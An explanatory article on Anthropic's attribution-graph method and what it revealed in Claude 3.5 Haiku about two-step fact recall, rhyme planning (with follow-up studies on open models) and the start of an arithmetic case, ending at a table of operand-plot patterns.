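# Planning, arithmetic and hallucination circuits found by attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

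## What is an attribution graph, and how is one made?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps inside a language model that led to one particular word of its output. Its nodes stand for things that were active inside the model while it processed a prompt, such as "Texas" or "say the name of a capital". Its edges show how strongly each node raised or lowered the activity of other nodes and the model's score for the output word. Attribution graphs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe in human terms what happens inside a trained neural network. A language model learns its methods for answering questions from large amounts of text, rather than having them programmed in, and those methods are stored in billions of numbers that a person cannot simply read off.

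Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on attribution graphs on March 27, 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tries much of it on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024 and at the time Anthropic's lightweight production model. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free code for making the graphs on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since worked with Anthropic's team on replications and extensions, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe in a joint write-up.

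The introductory example in the second paper is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires looking inside the model.

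### Tokens, layers and neurons

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. On the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%.

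The model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The textbook chapter *Transformers* shows the model as columns of stacked blocks above the input tokens. Each block contains an attention layer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and normalisation steps that rescale the numbers.

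Attention layers move information between positions. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determine which earlier tokens the model takes information from. In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce the answer at the last token, "is", so anything it has worked out at "Dallas" can reach the answer only through attention. MLP layers work within a single position. Each of their neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

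It is hard to explain a language model's answer by looking at which neurons were active, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this partly to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Ameisen and colleagues found that a neuron's strongest activations often make sense to a person while the weaker ones do not. Ignoring the weaker ones damaged the model's behaviour significantly more than the alternative they went on to use.

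Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of an obstacle this is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of the Anthropic case studies with plain neurons and reports analogous results. It adds that the learned alternatives to neurons also have drawbacks and introduce distortions, though it acknowledges that neurons tend to be harder to interpret.

### The cross-layer transcoder

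The alternative is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a second network trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers from more readable parts called features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often stands for something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". To train the transcoder, researchers run the original model on text without changing it, record the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers, and fit the transcoder to the recordings.

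Each feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream there. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and a(ℓ) for the activations of that layer's features. Then

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

The encoder matrix E(ℓ) has one row per feature. Multiplying it by x(ℓ) gives each feature a number, its pre-activation. The JumpReLU function keeps that number if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so each feature is either off or active to some degree.

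A feature can write to its own layer and to all later ones, with separate output weights for each. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ, written ŷ(ℓ), therefore adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier layer:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here the decoder matrix D(k→ℓ) turns the activations of layer k's features into additions to the MLP output at layer ℓ.

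Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the squared difference between the estimate and the true MLP output, summed over all layers. The second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, which rises with the feature's activation and the size of its output weights before levelling off. Without this penalty, the transcoder could use a great many features on every token, and the result would be as hard to interpret as the neurons were.

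Letting features write to several layers makes the explanations shorter. Models often repeat a computation over several layers just to keep information strong enough to matter later. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features when they used a transcoder with separate features for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features in layer 1.

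The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 features were active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it did not reproduce roughly a fifth of what the MLP layers computed.

### From the replacement model to a model of one prompt

The replacement model runs like the original, except that the transcoder's estimate replaces the true output of each MLP layer. Errors in these estimates build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts in a test set that excluded easy cases.

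That copy is too loose to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a tighter one for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and calculate the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and token position. They add each difference back as a fixed quantity called an error node, which has no interpretation. They also take the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model divides when it rescales the residual stream) from the original run and hold them constant.

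After these repairs, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, including the 98% probability for "Austin". The match holds only for this prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input and a different prompt needs a new set (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

The attention patterns and denominators are frozen because both are nonlinear, and there is no clean way to divide credit for a result among its causes in a nonlinear system. Once they are constants and the transcoder has replaced the MLP layers, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

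### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on a prompt. The prompt's token embeddings are at the bottom, and the most likely output tokens are at the top, with enough included to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. The middle contains the active features, each at a particular token position, and the error nodes.

An edge from a source node s to a target node t has the value

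A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between the two. The weight measures how far the source's output vectors, carried along the residual stream and through the frozen attention layers, line up with what the target's encoder detects. It sums over every such route that does not pass through another feature. An edge is thus a direct effect. Indirect effects appear as paths of several edges.

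Since everything between features is linear, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. The example below uses invented numbers for a single "Texas" feature.

| Source node (invented values) | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated feature | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.2 |
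| **Pre-activation of "Texas"** | | | **2.5** |

If the "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1, it is active with a value of 2.5. Without the edge from "Dallas", the sum would drop to 0.5, below the threshold, and the feature would be off. Without the edge from "state", the feature would still be on, at 1.9.

### Pruning and supernodes

A complete graph is too big to look at, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs do not fit well in memory.

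Pruning cuts the graph down to the nodes that matter most for the output. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges entering a node so that they add up to 1. In the invented example, the absolute values of the edges entering "Texas" sum to 3.1, so "Dallas" accounts for 2.0/3.1, or about 65%, of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" accounted for 40% of the input to the "Austin" output, the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" would have a strength of 0.65 × 0.40, or 0.26. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes until they have covered about 80% of the total influence, then prune the remaining edges in a similar way with a threshold of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose the thresholds by hand. For one prompt about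 an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236.

A person still has to interpret what remains. The researchers label a feature by looking at passages where it is active and at the tokens it makes more likely. Some features are easy to label, but others are only partly related to what matters on the prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph was active on landmarks in central Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues counted it among the "say Austin" features because its relevant effect on this prompt was to strongly promote the token "Austin".

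Several features usually have similar roles, and the researchers group these by hand into a supernode. The "capital" supernode contained four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", along with others that respond to the idea more generally, including one that was active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The "Texas" supernode contained features for different Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The "say a capital" supernode contained features that promote the names of capitals, some of states and some of countries. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

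Supernodes make the graphs readable, but they involve a lot of selection. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) examines a public graph of the Dallas question for Gemma, Google's open-weight model. Its own version of the graph had 1,182 features after filtering by influence, while the person who prepared the public version had picked out 22, in five named supernodes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas question.

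In the finished Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activated the "Texas" features. In parallel, the "capital" features activated "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both raised the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through the "say Austin" features. Alongside this two-step route, the graph had a shortcut edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypassed "Texas". The graph therefore supports both of the explanations that initially seemed to compete, with two-step reasoning and a more direct association operating side by side.

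### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. The error nodes make that model's output match Claude 3.5 Haiku's, but the two may reach it by different steps. The graph is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model.

Researchers test an attribution graph by strengthening, suppressing or inserting features in the original model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts. In what Ameisen and colleagues call constrained patching, they first run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer. They then choose a layer at which the intervention will end and run the model again. Up to that layer, they replace each MLP output with its recorded value plus or minus a multiple of what the chosen features write there. Later MLP layers compute as usual.

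Setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the answer, so researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because the intervention uses the same output weights from which the researchers calculated the edge. The informative effects are those further along, on the features that B is supposed to activate and above all on the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the output as their most important evidence. They also settled their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, which kept them from adjusting the groups to fit the results.

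For the Dallas prompt, the researchers suppressed the supernodes one at a time, setting each to −2 times its original activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals, giving Albany and Sacramento about a third of the probability each. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

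A more demanding test is to replace the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and found a matching graph with "California" where "Texas" had been. They then ran the original Dallas prompt again, suppressing the "Texas" features and inserting the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts.

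| Inserted features | City in the source prompt | Strength of insertion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The features for places that are not US states had to be activated much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit handling a question about a state.

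If the model had only retrieved "Austin" as the ending of a familiar sentence about Dallas, replacing Texas with California midway through the computation should not have produced the capital of California. Anthropic concludes in its summary for general readers that the model was combining independent facts rather than repeating a memorised response. That is a fair reading of the swap, but it leaves out the shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin". The "Dallas" features stayed active throughout the experiment, so they presumably still pushed towards "say Austin", and the two-step route overrode them. Because the researchers had inserted "California" at twice its normal strength and driven "Texas" below zero, the swap does not show how much each route contributed without intervention.

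*ADAG* (2026) adds some evidence from a different model. It traces a version of the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, using an automated system to group and describe the features. Steering a group labeled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7%, "Oklahoma" with 22.1% and "Atlanta" with 11.8%. Steering a group related to the first token of a capital city's name made the model answer "Texas", the state instead of its capital, with a probability of 93.4%. Steering many of the other groups had little effect, and for several of them "Austin" stayed above 95%.

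## Does the model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

The Dallas question needed a one-word answer, so its attribution graph covered a single forward pass. A line of verse takes one pass per token, and the rhyme constrains only the end of the line. To see how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this, Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," as the first line. Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers then tried to find when "rabbit" had entered the computation.

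### Two hypotheses

Lindsey and colleagues considered two ways a model could write a rhyming line. It could purely improvise, writing the beginning without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that both made sense and rhymed. Or it could plan, choosing an ending before starting the line and then writing the other words to fit it. They initially expected the model to improvise.

Improvising and planning can produce the same couplet, but they should give different attribution graphs. If the model improvised, features for the rhyme sound and the meaning of the line would jointly promote "rabbit" at "starving", the last token before the ending. No "rabbit" feature would need to be active earlier. If the model planned, "rabbit" features would be active before the second line began and would influence words in the middle of the line as well as the last one.

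### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers traced the graph back from the output "rabbit", with the second line complete up to "starving". An important part of the circuit was on the newline token after the first line, before any word of the second.

The path began at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activated features for words that rhyme with the sound "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features activated features on the newline token for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These planned-word features represent candidate rhymes and are active before the model writes the line ending in that word. They had positive edges to "say rabbit" features at "starving", six words later, which promoted the output. The full graph also had features for parts of possible endings, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

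Lindsey and colleagues found that the planned-word features were ordinary features for the word, of the kind that are also active when the model reads it. One for "green", which they took from another poem, responded to the word in many contexts and even to misspellings of it. Nothing about the features themselves marks them as part of a plan, so the evidence for planning is where they were active and what changed when the researchers altered them.

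### Changing the features at the newline

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the second line fixed up to "starving", changed features at the newline, and recorded the probabilities for the ending. In another, they made similar changes but let the model write the whole line, and used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each ending occurred. They suppressed features by setting them to −10 times their normal maximum on the prompt, or −15 times when injecting "green" into the fixed line.

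| Change at the newline | Ending, with the line fixed up to "starving" | Ending, with the whole line resampled |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
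| Suppress the "it" rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Replace it with the "ee" rhyme sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The most telling result with the line fixed is the 95% for "habit". A "starving habit" makes little sense, and a model that chose its last word from the words just before it would be unlikely to write that. The intervention changed only the features at the newline, not the text, and those features outweighed the meaning of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" also left the "habit" feature at 98% of its normal activity, so both candidates were available at once and the model could fall back on the second.

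Interventions could also change the rhyme sound while keeping the meaning. When the "it" sound was suppressed, the model named animals that could plausibly be starving but did not rhyme. When the "ee" sound replaced it, the model named an animal that rhymed with that sound. In the whole-line samples, suppressing the "it" sound produced endings such as "blabber" and "grabber", which fits the separate group of features for the "ab" in "grab".

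"Rabbit" had a probability of 81% in one column and only 22% in the other, with no change to the model in either case. The first figure is conditional on the words "His hunger was like a starving". The second is an average over every way in which the model might begin the line:

P(ending is "rabbit") = sum over all openings of P(opening) × P("rabbit" given that opening)

"Starving" usually describes an animal, so "rabbit" is the obvious ending once the model has written that word. Many other openings lead to different endings. One sampled line was "His love for veggies was quite a habit", where "rabbit" is very unlikely after "quite a". As a made-up example, if a quarter of openings gave "rabbit" a probability of 80% and the rest gave it 3%, its average probability would be about 22%. The published couplet ends in "rabbit" because the most likely token at each step happened to lead there,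 even though "habit" and "it" were more common endings overall.

The evidence for planning is how the probabilities for the line's last word changed when the researchers intervened six words earlier. An 81% probability for "rabbit" is not evidence by itself, because an improvising model that had already written "starving" would give a similar figure.

About a third of the unaltered lines in the table ended in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". After the researchers suppressed the planned-word features for both "rabbit" and "habit", 30% of lines still ended in "it", so the model evidently could reach this rhyme without either feature.

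### Why the newline matters

To test whether the location mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at different tokens in the prompt, one at a time. The probability of "green" rose only when they did this at the newline.

Adding a "green" feature right next to the ending had no effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the feature simply pushed the model towards writing "green" wherever it was added, the effect should have been strongest there. The later layers and tokens must therefore have been getting information about the ending specifically from the newline. As with "Dallas", the graph does not show why the model attended to that token.

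### Did the planned word shape the rest of the line?

The planning hypothesis predicts that the model will both store an ending in advance and write towards it. To test the second prediction, Lindsey and colleagues made a separate graph for "like", which the model wrote after "His hunger was" in the second line.

In this graph, the same "rabbit" features on the newline promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". These raised the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The suppression removed the comparison as well as the rhyme word, and the new wording suited "habit".

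The resampled lines changed in the same way. With "green" injected, the model wrote "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green" and "freeing it from the garden's green". The injected word overrode the rhyme scheme, since neither line rhymes with "grab it". Both lines are still reasonable English and lead up to "green".

Most of this evidence comes from one couplet, but the researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the eight lines printed as successes ends in "hare", although the injected word was "rabbit", so the feature may have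 represented the animal as well as the word.

The 70% figure measures how often the model uses an ending that someone else has put in place, not how often it plans one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the cross-layer transcoder may have missed planned words in the other poems because it had no features for them, or that Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

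### Is "planning" the right word?

The "rabbit" and "habit" features might simply become active by association, since carrots go with rabbits and "habit" rhymes with "grab it". They would then make "rabbit" or "habit" more likely later in the line, but the model wouldn't use them to choose the words before that.

Association would explain why the candidate words are present on the newline, and it could explain why the last word changed when the rest of the line was fixed. It explains changes in the middle of the line less well. If "rabbit" were merely in the background, suppressing it would make the word less frequent, but "like a" would have no particular reason to become "a powerful". Association also does not predict where an injected word should appear. When "green" was injected, 73% of lines ended in it, which is where a planned ending would be. Some of the other lines do look like the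 result of association, such as "debating whether it was green or red", in which the colour appears partway through.

Even so, the planning is modest. The link from "rabbit" to "like a" is a learned association between a word and the phrases that tend to come before it. The experiments don't show the model trying out several lines and comparing them. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a basic form of forward planning, in which the model selects a target in advance, and of backward planning, in which it works back from the target to the words that precede it. They use similar language for cases where the model worked backwards from an answer the user had hinted at.

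*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a later paper that shares an author with both of the Anthropic papers, tries to make these terms precise by proposing two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept more than one token later (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits (backward planning). If a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" already represented "Austin" when it read "Texas", this would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" anyway.

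*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but defines forward planning more loosely, as the creation of early representations that encode properties of a later word, such as its rhyme sound. This difference in definition causes much of the disagreement about planning in verse. Suppose a model stores the sound "-ight" at the end of the first line and uses it only on reaching the last word of the second. Maar and colleagues would count this as forward planning, but in Lindsey and colleagues' terms it is improvisation, because an improvising model also has to know what sound it needs. The model's behaviour in the middle of the line is therefore a better guide than the label a study gives its result.

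### Evidence from before the rhyme experiments

The idea that networks might look ahead predates 2025. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites earlier work on board games, including a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Chess rewards looking ahead, but it was less clear that a network trained to predict text would do it.

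Earlier evidence of planning in language models came mostly from decoding. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict something a model had not yet written from its internal activations. Pal and colleagues decoded future tokens in 2023, and Pochinkov tried to decode the topic of a paragraph before a model began writing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* argues that successful decoding does not show planning. If a model always counted 0, 2, 4, 6, its future tokens would be easy to predict even though it had no need to plan them. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Lindsey and colleagues went beyond decoding by changing the representation and observing that the model wrote a different line.

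Models also show little sign of preparing far ahead in ordinary text. Ma and Rui trained probes on passages from a large general collection and found that accuracy fell steadily the further ahead the probes predicted. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. On rhyming couplets, a probe at the newline did far better, although the rhyming word was on average eight tokens away. If models do prepare endings, they seem to do so when the text requires a particular kind of ending.

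### Tests on open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment. Several groups have instead looked for similar behaviour in open-weight models, with mixed results.

The simplest test of planning is whether a model chooses "a" or "an" to suit the noun it will write next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to write "an" because "accountant" is coming. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tried this on five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The two smallest always wrote "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and its "accountant" features were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model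 had failed made it much better, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. The effects were far weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, which shows that the "accountant" features worked partly through intermediate features for the article.

In a related task that asked how many dogs were left, models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still chose the wrong verb, writing "there are 1 dog".

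In couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen models showed little sign of planning when they began the second line. The researchers collected 985 first lines, of which the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a proper rhyme, and made attribution graphs for lines that rhymed. Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line, from which it fetched the rhyme sound. This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

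To test the mechanism, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed as well. But those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model supply it, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original line as after the altered one. They concluded that the Qwen models planned forward but not backward. There were a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

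Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, Qwen models among them. They did not use transcoders. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ight", they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines, and used 85 of them to calculate a steering vector:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

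The researchers added this vector to the residual stream at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. That result alone is not evidence against improvisation, because a model that chose its rhyme only when it reached the rhyming word would also attend to the last word of the first line.

Their test of backward planning is more informative. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending, so it no longer had the line it was supposed to rhyme with. Every model still produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. For example, Gemma2 9B (a 9-billion-parameter model from Google) originally wrote "Soaring above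 where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions. The Qwen experiment kept the steering in place while the model chose its last word, so the new rhyme was available whichever line came before it. This could have hidden a small contribution from the line itself. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which left the model only the second line to go on and should make weaker effects detectable. Both studies also found most of the adjustment close to the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer, each with its own attention pattern). These mattered at only a few positions, usually towards the end of the line. Preparing the last few words for a rhyme is a kind of backward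 planning, but a more limited kind than composing a whole line around its ending.

### Is the newline special in other models?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, intervention worked only at the newline. Most open models in Maar and colleagues' study behaved differently. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui studied the same question in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each family. To test whether the models used this information, they copied an internal state from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its state at one token with the state from a line ending in "fear". A successful patch at the last word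 produced the continuation "and hoped that someone would appear".

Patching the newline changed the rhyme substantially in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where the success rate peaked at 63%. That figure is uncertain, because it comes from five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. In Gemma's early layers the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, and from around layer 30 it depended on the newline instead. Five attention heads carried most of the information from that word to the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect, although the probes had found the rhyme there. This supports the objection to treating decoding as evidence of planning.

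The patching results also cannot show whether Gemma-3-27B had chosen a specific word. Copying the whole state at the newline transfers the rhyme sound along with any candidate words, and Ma and Rui counted any output with the new sound as a success. Gemma-3-27B may have an equivalent of the "rabbit" features, but Ma and Rui did not look for one in this experiment.

For smaller models, the evidence is largely negative. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported finding Claude's planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, where steering also worked at only one token. But that token was the last one before the rhyming word, where an injected feature can directly affect the output. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note withdrawing the claim about the site and keeping only the finding that a single position mattered.

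In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested the role of the newline in four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. With three of them, he supplied the first three lines of a poem, steered the model at the newline and let it write the fourth, producing 8,640 lines across all conditions. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

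Jacopin found his features by searching for ones that promote rhyming words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced graphs back from finished lines. His method favours features that act on the very next token, so it could have missed a plan stored in some other form. To check for such a plan, he also patched the whole newline state in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. The rhyme moved to the new sound in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes a hidden plan at the newline unlikely in that model. Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, and his results are not evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

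These studies suggest that size only partly explains whether a model has useful rhyme information at the newline. Small models show none, but Gemma2 9B shows some and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B shows none. Architecture or training seems to matter too. A model without this information at the newline could still plan, by storing its target at the last word of the first line and writing towards it. Maar and colleagues' results suggest that many models do this to some extent.

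### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic later studied the carrot couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of the model was trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewarded the pair when the reconstruction was close to the original. The description of the activation at the newline after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the rhyme.

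To check that this was related to the model's behaviour, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model at the newline only. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers, as in the line "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

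This is useful support because it does not depend on a cross-layer transcoder or on researchers grouping features by hand, but it is weaker than the original experiments in other ways. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also changed the poem's subject from carrots to cheese, which would favour a mouse even without a planned ending. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong. The one for this couplet included a phrase about a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

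Opus 4.6 may also have seen the couplet in its training data. Anthropic published it in March 2025, before releasing Opus 4.6, and the newer model's unedited second line matched Claude 3.5 Haiku's word for word. If Opus 4.6 had seen it, "rabbit" at the newline could reflect memory of the published couplet as much as planning of a new one, so an unpublished couplet would have been a better test.

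## How does the model add 36 and 59?

Claude 3.5 Haiku reads and writes small numbers as single tokens, so it answers a sum such as 36+59 in one forward pass. It has to produce both digits of 95 together, whereas someone adding on paper writes the 5 first, carries a 1 and then works out the 9.

It might simply have memorised the answer, since there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99. Alternatively, it might have learned the schoolbook method and gone through the steps internally. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they found a different method. Some features worked out the last digit of the answer while others estimated how large it was, and the model combined the two. (The researchers added "calc:" because their 18-layer research model does much better with it. Haiku doesn't need it.)

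### Operand plots

For small sums, researchers can try every possible input, so they can label a feature more exactly than they can from sample passages. An operand plot is a 100-by-100 grid with one axis for each number in the sum. Each square shows how active a single feature was at the "=" token for that pair of numbers. The grid covers all 10,000 sums, so it fully describes what the feature responds to on this kind of prompt. The idea came from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which included similar plots for individual neurons.

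A feature that responds to the sum produces diagonal lines in the plot, because all the pairs that add up to the same number, such as 36+59 and 37+58, lie on one diagonal. A feature that responds to only one of the numbers produces horizontal or vertical stripes. In the labels below, an underscore stands for any digits and "~" means "approximately".

| Pattern in the operand plot | What activates the feature | Example from the 36+59 graph |
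|---|---|---|
| Stripes | One of the two numbers | "add _9" |
| Grid of points, ten squares apart | A combination of last digits | "_6 + _9" |
| Smeared spot | A combination of approximate sizes | "~36 + ~60" |
| Thin diagonals, ten squares apart | The last digit of the sum | "sum = _5" |
| Broad diagonal band | The approximate size of the sum | "sum ~92" |

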